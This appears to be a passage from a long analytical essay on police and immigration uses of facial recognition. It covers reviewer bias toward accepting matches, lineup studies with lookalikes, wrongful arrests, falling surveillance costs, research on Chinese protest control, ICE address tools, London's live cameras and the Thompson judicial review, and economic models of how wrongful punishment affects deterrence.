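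Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) report a similar effect in *When experience does not promote expertise*, where security professionals fail to detect rare fake IDs. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) report that people who mostly see matching fingerprints more often mistake a non-match for a match. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on fake IDs, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. It argues that the effect would be stronger at a real checkpoint, where perhaps fewer than one traveller in a hundred uses someone else's ID.

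The evidence is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that two earlier studies found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare. Several studies found that people became more willing to say "match", which can make them right more often overall but gives less protection to the few people the software has misidentified.

Mueller and colleagues used a real algorithm that got every pair right. Participants judged each of 160 pairs, 16 of them mismatches, first alone and then after seeing the algorithm's answer. The researchers told them that it had been over 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. Participants improved with its help, but none got every pair right. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" soon became biased towards answering "match", even when judging a pair before the algorithm's answer appeared. Those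 who saw a similarity score shifted towards "match" much less, and they changed their minds less often when the score was close to the threshold.

This result supports showing officers a score, but Mueller and colleagues told participants what the score meant and where the threshold was. A score like the 93 percent in Dillon's case could still mislead an officer who hadn't been given that explanation.

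Better software can still reduce the number of wrong people accepted, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. On Papesh and Goldinger's figures, if half of 1,000 results are wrong and reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, they accept 125 wrong people. If a tenth are wrong and reviewers miss half, they accept 50. The software makes a fifth as many errors, but reviewers accept two fifths as many wrong people. If fewer than 5 percent of the results are wrong, reviewers will accept fewer than 50 wrong people even if they stop checking altogether.

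Edakoth and colleagues' figures also support this. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers accept 8.5 percent, or 85. A threshold with a rate of one in 100,000 produces ten, of which reviewers accept 21 percent, or about two. The stricter threshold leaves far fewer people wrongly identified, but each one looks more like the person sought and will have more trouble convincing anybody of the mistake. The total number of misidentifications can still grow if an agency responds to better software by running many more searches.

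Officers also rarely learn from their mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience improves accuracy only if people find out whether they were right. An investigator who accepts a false match may find out months later, when prosecutors drop the case, and one who wrongly rejects a true match may never find out.

### When the witness agrees with the software

Police often check a facial recognition match by showing the person's photograph to a witness, but the witness may pick an innocent person because of the same resemblance that caused the software's error.

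In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens more often when the gallery is larger. They used police booking photographs of Black men and recruited 104 people at the University of Notre Dame as witnesses. Each participant studied a photograph of a "suspect", then had to correctly sort eight pictures into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a one-minute break, they saw a lineup of six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each was the suspect. Each participant did this for six suspects.

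Some lineups contained the real suspect and five fillers. In the others, the researchers kept the same fillers but replaced the suspect with the most similar stranger that a face search found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs.

| Photograph in the suspect's place | Witness picks it | Witness picks a filler | Witness picks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real suspect | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
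| Closest stranger among 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest stranger among 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the smallest gallery, the lineup was nearly fair to the innocent man. Witnesses picked him 8.2 percent of the time and each filler about 6.4 percent of the time on average. With the largest gallery, they picked him 20.2 percent of the time, more than twice the 8.5 percent average for each filler. The fillers no longer protected him because he looked more like the culprit than they did.

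These numbers make it possible to calculate what a witness's choice is worth. Let q be the chance, before the lineup, that the candidate is the right person, and let w be the chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent. Witnesses picked the real suspect 54.9 percent of the time, so after a witness has picked the candidate, the chance that he is the right person is:

0.549q / (0.549q + (1 − q)w)

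If the witness's choice were independent of the search, the chance that the witness picks an innocent man, w, would be the same however the police had found him. Suppose witnesses would pick an innocent suspect found without the search 8.2 percent of the time, as in the smallest gallery. An officer who assumes independence would also use 8.2 percent for a man found by searching 24,000 photographs, when the officer should use 20.2 percent.

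| Chance that the candidate is right before the lineup | After the witness picks him, assuming independence | After the witness picks him, using the large-gallery figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 40% |
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% |

In the first row, the officer thinks the candidate is probably guilty when he is more likely to be innocent. The witness's choice is still some evidence of guilt, since witnesses picked the real suspect more often than the lookalike, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

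The experiment was small, with only eight suspects. The result for the largest gallery comes from 104 lineups, in which witnesses picked the lookalike 21 times, and that gallery came from a different release of the photograph collection. Real witnesses may be frightened, see the culprit only briefly and view the lineup weeks later. In a real investigation, an examiner would normally choose from the top candidates, but Argueta and colleagues expect this to make little difference because all the candidates will look like the culprit. Police galleries are much larger than those in the experiment, so the real effect could be considerably stronger. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest covered about 49 million photographs.

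Argueta and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Average confidence on a scale of one to ten was 6.2 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference between the largest and smallest could be chance, and the averages also include witnesses who picked fillers.

Evidence independent of her face could have cleared Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police put an old driver's licence photograph of her in a lineup, and the victim of a carjacking picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim hadn't described the culprit as pregnant. An Indiana law now forbids police to hold a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

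### Ignorance and blame

In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), Jeffrey Vagle, a law professor at Georgia State University, offers a broader explanation of why police accept wrong results. He argues that AI tools produce ignorance when they are supposed to provide knowledge. ("Agnotology" is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance.) Officers can't see how the software reached its answer, and once they have an answer they stop looking for other evidence. They come to trust the tool over their own judgment, and the department can blame the tool when it is wrong.

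The claim about trust has the most support, but much of the evidence Vagle gives for it comes from other fields. He cites research on airline pilots who relied on automated systems instead of their own judgment. The comparison is reasonable because pilots and officers both supervise a machine that is usually right. But a pilot who trusts a faulty instrument may die in a crash, a risk officers don't face when they trust a false match. The experiments by Howard and colleagues are better evidence because they measured the bias on faces, and they found a smaller effect than the term "cognitive surrender" suggests.

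Vagle also draws on studies finding that chatbots flatter their users and that people credit them with moral judgment. Those findings may apply to an officer who asks a language model to draft a report. They have little to do with a face search, which returns photographs and doesn't converse. His argument that AI tools close off inquiry by giving one "best" answer fits Mobile Fortify, which shows an agent a name, better than it fits a search that returns 200 candidates.

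The claim about ignorance is partly right. An investigator can't find out which features of Lipps's face produced the match, but nobody needed to know that to discover the mistake, because her bank records placed her in Tennessee. Testers can also measure how often a program goes wrong without understanding how it works, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the British police software. The ignorance that led to Lipps's jailing was mostly about her rather than the software, and a phone call might have corrected it.

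The evidence that departments blame the machine is mixed. Vagle's main example is Lipps's case, and he notes that police never apologized to her. But Fargo's chief admitted "investigative errors" by people and pointed to a neighbouring department as the source of the lead. In Dillon's case, the office that runs the search system said that only the officer was liable. In both cases, officials blamed people and agencies more than the software. Adensamer and Klausner's term "responsibility vacuum" describes these cases better. They use it for cases of discrimination in which managers, programmers and those who check the software share responsibility so loosely that nobody answers for the result.

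Vagle also suggests that using AI in good faith can protect a department from paying for its mistakes. That protection is far from complete, since Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000. But Woodruff lost her lawsuit against the city's police, according to a news report that Argueta and colleagues cite.

Some police organizations take the opposite view, that automation makes officers more accountable. Vagle says this may be true in some cases, but that the problems will outweigh most of the benefits. He offers no measurement to support that judgment, and the police organizations' argument deserves more attention. When a detective suspects a man on a hunch, there is no record of why, and nobody else can repeat the reasoning. A face search can leave a log of who ran it, which photograph they used, whom the software returned and with what scores, and an outsider can repeat the search.

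Records also make bias easier to find. To show how much more harm biased software can do, Adensamer and Klausner compare a biased caseworker, who might deal with 3,000 people a year, with a biased program that 300 caseworkers use on 900,000. But one program is also easier to test than 300 caseworkers, and a single correction would reach everyone.

An audit trail helps only if somebody keeps it and the people affected can see it. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's shared search system admitted that it didn't really audit searches for misuse. Privacy SOS describes a widespread failure to tell defendants that police used face recognition in their cases, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know about a search can't ask for its log.

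## What a correct identification lets a government do

Even if the software never misidentified anyone and officers checked every result, a government could still use it to find out who went to a protest, who wrote an anonymous post and where a particular immigrant slept last night. Police have always been able to learn such things about a few people, but not about everyone, because following or reading about one person took up somebody's working week.

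### The price of following one person

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided the case of Antoine Jones, whose car federal agents had tracked by GPS for 28 days. Five of the nine justices thought that tracking him for that long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The police would then have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft to watch a car for four weeks.

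Alito gave no prices, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Secretly following a car costs $275 an hour, because it takes five cars, each with an agent, to ensure that one can follow whichever way the target turns. Fitting a GPS device takes two agents an hour, removing it takes them another hour, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month.

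| Method | Cost of 28 days | People an agency could follow for $184,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $184,800 | 1 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $70,760 | 2 |
| GPS device | $240 | 770 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint (2009 price) | $30 | 6,160 |

Following someone round the clock for 28 days with five agents takes 3,360 hours, more than a year's work for one agent. Doing it with a GPS device takes four hours. A supervisor who has to commit a year of an agent's time will want a good reason to suspect the person, and will probably turn down a request to follow a local activist. The labor required protected people without any law, and no law replaced that protection when GPS reduced the labor.

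Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the previous technique. This test would allow the radio beeper but not the GPS device. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. They also answer an objection from an earlier Supreme Court case, that such a rule treats police efficiency as unconstitutional. They reply that efficiency is desirable, but that police power should not increase radically without new legal limits.

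The objection is right about Jones himself. If the FBI would otherwise have followed him with five cars, the device saved the public over $184,000 and took away no privacy that he would have kept. The other 769 people whom the agency can now afford to follow do lose privacy. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) addresses this loss more directly by proposing a cap on the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period.

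The 2014 prices cover collecting locations but not studying them afterwards. Somebody still had to look through a month of tracking data, watch the video or read the letters. Face search and language models reduce the cost of that work. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the police's fixed face recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, during a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests. The police counted one arrest for every 35 minutes of use, so the cameras ran for about 100 hours and checked more than one face a second, faster than any officer could compare faces with a list of wanted people.

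AI saves even more labour on text. One of the AI platforms planned for American immigration enforcement can analyse 8 billion social media posts a day. At five seconds a post, about 1.4 million people would have to work an eight-hour day to read them all. AI can check cars just as easily. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates across the United States, scans 20 billion vehicles a month and puts the results in a searchable national database.

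Arrests remain expensive. An agency that can identify a million people but has officers to arrest only ten thousand must choose among them, and easier identification gives it a much longer list to choose from. Some punishments, such as canceling a visa or a benefit, require no officers, only a change to a record, so cost now does little to limit how many people a government can punish this way.

### The case against a perfect tool

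In a 2018 essay, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the best-known argument against accurate face recognition, which they called the perfect tool for oppression. People can't easily hide or change their faces. Governments already hold named photographs from passports and driving licences, and cameras already cover many streets. Face recognition software therefore lets governments use those cameras to identify people from a distance without their knowledge, and it becomes more effective as its accuracy improves. Hartzog and Selinger want a ban instead of regulation because they expect any permitted use to spread until people treat it as normal.

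Defenders of the technology reply that a ban would also stop searches for murderers and missing children, and that democracies have managed to regulate other powerful tools, such as wiretaps. Whether permitted uses spread depends on the country and its courts. Hartzog and Selinger, writing with Johanna Gunawan in *Privacy Nicks* (2024), answer that courts decide what violates privacy partly by asking what people expect, and that people get used to being watched. If the law ignores each small intrusion, people come to expect less privacy, and the legal standard falls too.

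This makes public opinion hard to use as evidence. In a survey for the London mayor's policing office, 85 percent of respondents supported live face recognition to find serious offenders and people at risk. The police can take this as consent, while Hartzog and Selinger can take it as a sign that Londoners have got used to the cameras. A survey taken before the cameras arrived would help to decide between these interpretations.

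*Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) suggests judging any police technology by assuming that someone will abuse it, then working out what limits it needs. The objection is that a tyrant could also abuse tax records and prisons, which few people propose to abolish, and might ignore the limits anyway. Ferguson would spread control over several institutions, including local communities, so that one bad government can't remove every check at once. His test is a sensible way to design a system, but it can't show that a particular government is likely to abuse that system.

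Researchers had found that face analysis programs made more errors on Black faces, and many people called for companies to train them on more Black people. In 2017, Nabil Hassein, a Black software developer, objected that he saw no reason to help. He argued that the police and other institutions that already oppress Black people would mostly be the ones controlling these systems on a large scale, so making Black faces easier to read would make that oppression easier.

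The wrongful arrests count against Hassein's position. In 2020, Detroit's police used error-prone software to search only for Black people. The software's bias did not protect Black residents from searches, and it exposed them to mistakes as well. Robert Williams would have been better off if the software had not matched him to the suspect. Hassein's position is consistent only as part of a campaign against the whole system, which is how he meant it. If an engineer followed it at a company that will sell the software regardless, more innocent people would go to jail.

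*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes a similar point through satire. Its invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, uses an algorithm to find old people with few friends, sends drones to collect them and turns them into food. An audit finds that the algorithm is biased, selecting 44.6 percent of white men but only 11.2 percent of Black women. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, after which it selects between 41 and 57 percent of every group. The company also adds a ten-second chance to appeal to a human operator and a website where anyone can check their own score. With these changes, the system meets accepted standards of fairness, accountability and transparency.

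The satire objects to the algorithm's purpose, and it also shows that the audit makes the outcome worse. The engineers achieve equality by selecting far more people from every group that the algorithm had mostly spared. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire with a language model that can adjust its choice of victims to suit any society's values.

However, face search can serve a legitimate purpose, such as finding a murderer, while the mulching algorithm serves only to kill elderly people for food. Nobody would want that algorithm to be more accurate, but a murdered man's family has good reason to want a more accurate face search. Keyes and colleagues show that fixing errors is not enough to justify a tool, but not that fixing them is pointless when the tool serves both good and bad purposes.

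People who discuss police tools can tell these objections apart. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics in Britain to assess 13 uses of AI. All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself. All three groups that rated live face recognition called it medium risk, meaning that police should use it only in specific settings with rigorous checks. The organizers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so the participants don't represent the public, but many had thought hard about police bias.

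A tool accurate enough to catch every offender could also preserve bad laws indefinitely, because people often discover that a law is wrong by knowing someone who breaks it. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike made this argument in a 2013 essay, *We Should All Have Something to Hide*. Until 1962, every American state made sex between men a crime. If the police had caught everyone who broke these laws, Marlinspike argued, few people would have seen a gay couple living an ordinary life, and the majority would have had less reason to change its mind.

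Ulysses Grant took the opposite view in his first inaugural address, in 1869. He said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". When the police ignore most offenders, a bad law hurts only an unlucky or unpopular few, and everyone else can put up with it. Weak enforcement has also protected people who did serious harm. Many police officers used to treat a husband's violence against his wife as a private matter, and progress meant enforcing the law more.

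The argument is strongest for conduct between willing adults. A robbery victim usually goes to the police, so robbers already risk arrest without mass surveillance. Two people who both want to break a law have no reason to report each other, and often only surveillance would expose them. Accurate surveillance therefore adds most to the enforcement of laws against consensual conduct, where mistaken moral laws have been common. But current tools fall far short of perfect enforcement, and a country can also learn from places with different laws, as other American states did after a few legalized cannabis.

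A related worry is that a tool can work against crime and still intrude too much on everyone else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this in August 2026 in reply to a writer named Lehman, who had defended police cameras. It imagined a government camera outside Lehman's house that might prevent every burglary but would also let officials know when he walked his dog and when his children left for school. Lehman could answer that the police have no interest in his routine, and that is true for most people most of the time. The exceptions are people whom the government has a reason to dislike, and there is evidence about them from China.

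### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether Chinese authorities buy face recognition to control protest and whether it works. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. These included protests, political demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between face recognition companies and police or other security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system covering at least 30 million people.

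They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time, using this equation:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

Here AI is the amount of face recognition that the security agencies in prefecture i bought in the quarter after t, and Unrest is the number of episodes in quarter t. The term α removes changes that affected all of China in the same quarter, and γ removes lasting differences between prefectures. X stands for local conditions such as income and population, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β measures how purchases respond to unrest.

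An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 more episodes, preceded an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases, or 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, so the authorities seem to have been reacting to it.

A factory closure could cause both protests and new police spending, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest caused by the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people protest, but don't directly affect whether police departments buy software. The effect was larger with this method, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

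Showing that the software reduced protest is harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that favoured protest, and found that it produced less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more face recognition. Software bought by hospitals, banks and schools made no such difference, which suggests that the result wasn't due to some places being richer or more modern.

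Security agencies that bought more of the software later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This supports the argument about cost, since the software was apparently doing work officers used to do.

The study doesn't show that the software identified protesters correctly. Protest could also have fallen because people believed the cameras would recognize them, just as a polygraph can produce confessions without detecting lies. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data on unrest come from news reports, which censorship could skew, though the results were similar for types of event that censors probably treat differently.

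The political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier stage of Chinese surveillance in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). In his theory, a ruler doesn't know which citizens are dangerous opponents. The ruler can use public services to keep everyone content, but this is expensive because loyal citizens receive them too. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the ruler can target them for punishment, which is called selective repression, and spend less on everyone else.

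Xu tested this on Chinese counties, which introduced a police surveillance system at different times. He compared the change in counties that had just adopted it with the change over the same period in counties that hadn't. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. Counties didn't adopt the system in random order, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result.

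If Xu is right, correct identification can harm people whom the police never look for. A farmer with no interest in politics may get a worse clinic because county officials no longer fear an uprising and have less reason to keep him happy. A count of arrests, wrongful or rightful, would not include this harm.

Some parts of this mechanism carry over to democracies more than others. The fall in cost carries over fully, because facial recognition software costs as little to use in London as in Heilongjiang. Companies can also export the products. Chinese companies that won a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest were producing about 49 percent more software within two years, and the contract tripled their chance of starting to export.

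The incentive to use surveillance against critics is weaker in a democracy. An elected government that arrested activists and cut services would face courts, newspapers and an election, while Xu's ruler mainly fears an uprising. But foreign students and immigrants without citizenship can't vote and often have fewer rights in court than citizens, so the Chinese results are a better guide to how a democracy might treat them than to how it would treat its voters.

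### People whom American immigration agencies named correctly

With correct addresses, ICE can use ELITE, the tool that uses a language model to copy addresses out of documents, to find places where many people it might detain could live. ELITE maps possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and scores how likely the address is to be current. This description comes from 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which used internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony.

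ELITE lets officers start with a map, choose a neighbourhood with many possible targets and send a large team there, rather than go to one house with a warrant for one man. Each arrest then takes fewer resources, but neighbours, including citizens, face a raid on their street because of who lives nearby.

Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. If they are correct, the people on the map may have revealed where they live by applying for help with health care. Others who hear of this may stop applying, and more accurate data would make their fear of applying more reasonable.

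A senior ICE official told a border security conference in Phoenix that agents effectively had a list of 20 million people on their iPhones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. The official said that Palantir's systems had helped agents more quickly find houses to raid and people to arrest. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million immigrants lived in the United States without full legal status in 2023. Unless that estimate is far too low, the list also includes people with permission to stay, people who have left, or duplicate entries.

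ICE's defenders can say that deportation law applies to everyone who breaks it, that voters in 2024 chose a president who had promised mass deportations, and that accurate addresses keep agents from going to the wrong homes. 404 Media reports that most people in ICE detention have no criminal conviction, though people can be deported without one. Critics reply that past governments left most of these people alone, and that millions built families and businesses on that understanding. This is Marlinspike's argument applied to immigration, where many Americans found the law tolerable for decades partly because nobody could enforce it fully.

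The protesters and observers that agents have scanned or recorded have a different complaint, because they were not breaking any law. In Maine, two women who had watched immigration agents at work sued the Department of Homeland Security in February 2026. One of them, Colleen Fagan, had filmed an agent recording her details. When she asked why, he said the agency had a "nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The department denied having a database of domestic terrorists.

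If the agent was telling the truth, an accurate scan would make Fagan's position worse, because the entry would certainly be about her. If he was bluffing, he could still frighten observers who believed him. Either way, a lower error rate would not address the women's objection that the government was punishing them for lawfully watching its agents.

Once a government has a person's name, it can punish them with little effort, for example by revoking a visa. In 2024, Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University in Massachusetts, co-wrote a student newspaper article criticizing the university's response to calls to divest from Israel. The State Department revoked her visa without telling her, and in March 2025 masked agents seized her on the street. She spent about six weeks in detention in Louisiana before a judge ordered her release. The government had identified her correctly,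 and it didn't need AI to do so because her name was on the article.

AI matters more for increasing the number of people the government can examine, as in the State Department's searches of foreigners' social media. But this campaign also relied partly on cheap human work. An ICE official testified at a 2025 trial in Boston that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. That September, the judge, William Young, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over their political speech.

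The government argues that a visa is a privilege it may withdraw from a guest who supports terrorists. That would justify some revocations if the evidence showed real support for terrorism. But correctly matching a flagged post to its author doesn't settle whether criticism of a war amounts to such support. Officials have to decide that, and better matching won't improve their decision.

### London's live cameras

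London has the best documented case for accurate face recognition. The Metropolitan Police puts cameras on vans or lampposts and sends officers to speak to anyone who matches a watchlist. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* covers the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and led to 962 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces scanned.

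More than a quarter of those arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. The courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the Met wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. At the Notting Hill Carnival, cameras identified a man whom the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. Officers had presumably stopped looking for him long before. When identification takes few police resources, it becomes worthwhile to look for someone who wouldn't justify a team of detectives, which benefits this man's victim but also threatens activists.

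The cameras made ten false alerts in the year, and none led to an arrest. Officers didn't stop four of the people misidentified and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 percent of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that were wrong was also small. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, the cameras flagged at least about 1,900 people, and about one in 200 of them was the wrong person.

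Some of the people who were correctly flagged but not wanted were living under court orders. Police stopped one registered sex offender in Lewisham to check that he was obeying his order, and found an app on his phone that hid his browsing history. He is serving 20 months in prison. The alert showed only that he was there, not that he had broken the order. The case shows that the cameras also make it easy to supervise people after they leave court, though many people will think this was a good use of them.

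The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. That is true only under certain assumptions. About 13.5 percent of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census. If the same share of people passing the cameras were Black, and everyone was equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance of at least eight of the ten being Black would be about one in 260,000. If half the passers-by were Black, the chance would still be only about one in 18.

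The Met's statement could be true if it put the cameras mostly in areas with many Black residents, or if many of the people on its watchlists were Black, since false matches tend to resemble the people police are looking for. In either case, the imbalance would come from police decisions, and better software wouldn't remove it.

Later figures are similar. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and led to 1,010 arrests. A motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) put false alerts in 2025 at 12 and total arrests so far at more than 2,100.

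Whether the cameras reduce crime is less certain. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the Met's figures for Croydon, where crime fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21 percent. The Met's comparison doesn't include a similar area without cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway. Accuracy doesn't guarantee results either. The trial at London's rail stations made only one false match but cost £320,000, and Liang reports that it did not lead directly to any arrests.

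### Shaun Thompson's case

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that helps young people affected by violence, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when police facial recognition cameras misidentified him as his brother. According to the High Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He says the stop left him angry and afraid that it would happen again.

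According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), the brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Police were therefore treating the alleged victim as the suspect.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met in court. Carlo said that she avoided protests and public events where the police were using the cameras, so they had a chilling effect on her even though the software had never misidentified her.

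They accepted that the police may use live face recognition, but argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use it and whom to look for. European human rights law requires a policy that interferes with private life or protest to be clear enough that people can foresee how the police will apply it. The case concerned only the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after the police stopped Thompson.

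In April 2026 two judges rejected the claim. The policy allows live face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to weigh the effect on protest before each use. The judges found that these rules prevented arbitrary decisions.

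According to Page, the Met finds crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and ranking them on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter of each local command's area count as hotspots. The rule is clear but loose, because a quarter of the hexagons in every area will qualify however low crime falls. The claimants wanted to use expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, but the judges refused to allow them because they didn't bear on whether the policy was clear enough to be lawful.

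The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety" and said the technology works (the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). The judges had said they were not deciding the merits of face recognition as a policing tool. They also did not decide whether the cameras were necessary, because nobody had asked them to. Page adds that the claimants barely argued discrimination and that the judges declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

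The Met's good record depends on its rules as much as on its software. It immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match, while American border officers can keep photographs of people their app fails to match. It also looks mainly for people already wanted by the police or a court. The same cameras would work equally well with a different watchlist, and critics expect the lists to grow. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) urged residents to tell the government that they don't want the cameras on their streets.

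One new kind of list already exists, for administrative immigration enforcement. The Home Office has defended using live face recognition for this purpose, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Big Brother Watch objects to expanding the technology's use in this way. The3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, objects that mistakes in immigration records could lead the cameras to flag people who have every right to be there. In such cases the camera would have matched the face correctly.

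## Whether errors limit or worsen the abuse of these tools

A government that wants to punish its critics has to find them first. A tool that often names the wrong people or sends officers to old addresses might therefore protect critics by wasting the government's time. Wrongful arrests also lead to lawsuits, like the one Detroit settled for $300,000.

Lawsuits do less to restrain an agency with a large budget. Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026) puts ICE's 2025 budget at $28.7 billion, nearly three times the previous year's. A thousand settlements the size of Detroit's would cost about 1 percent of that.

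### Why punishing the innocent weakens obedience

Errors can also weaken the deterrent effect of punishment, as the economist Ivan Png argued in 1986. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) summarizes his argument that acquitting the guilty makes crime more rewarding and convicting the innocent makes obeying the law less so.

Let S be what a punishment costs the person who suffers it, p the chance of punishment for someone who breaks the law, and q the chance for someone who obeys it. A person who would gain g from a crime can expect g − pS by committing it and −qS by staying honest. Staying honest is the better choice when:

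g < (p − q)S

The right-hand side is the incentive to obey. If the punishment is a $10,000 fine, p is 50 percent and q is 10 percent, the incentive is worth $4,000. If the police adopt software that raises q to 30 percent, it falls to $2,000, even though they punish as many offenders as before. If p also rises by 20 points, the incentive returns to $4,000, but the police are punishing many more people without giving anyone a better reason to obey than they had at the start.

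The formula assumes that innocent and guilty people receive the same punishment. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts, perhaps because judges doubted their guilt. Lighter sentences for innocent people would make q matter less.

The chance of punishing an innocent person, q, matters more when people are averse to risk. A fine hurts more when a person has less money, and an innocent person has no proceeds from a crime to offset it. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this in experiments where people chose whether to steal from each other under different chances of punishing the innocent and letting the guilty go free. Both errors increased stealing, and punishing the innocent increased it more.

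*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2006) argues that mistakes of identity don't weaken deterrence, an objection that applies directly to face search. When the police blame the wrong man for a robbery, he could be an honest man or someone who robbed a different shop. If both run the same risk q of being wrongly blamed, and the offender also runs a risk p of being punished for his own crime, the offender's total risk is p + q. With a punishment of S, the incentive to obey is (p + q − q)S, or pS, because the risk of being wrongly blamed cancels out.

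Garoupa and Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that this happens only in very limited circumstances. One reason to agree is that police usually stop looking for a robber once they think they have caught him, so a wrong identification also lowers the chance of catching the real one.

Isaac Ehrlich had objected in 1982 that a wrongful conviction makes the police look effective, and may deter other people, if the public believes the convicted man is guilty. The effect lasts only while the mistake stays hidden. In the United States, arrests after false face matches have taken between two months and nearly five years to become public, so police may benefit for a while.

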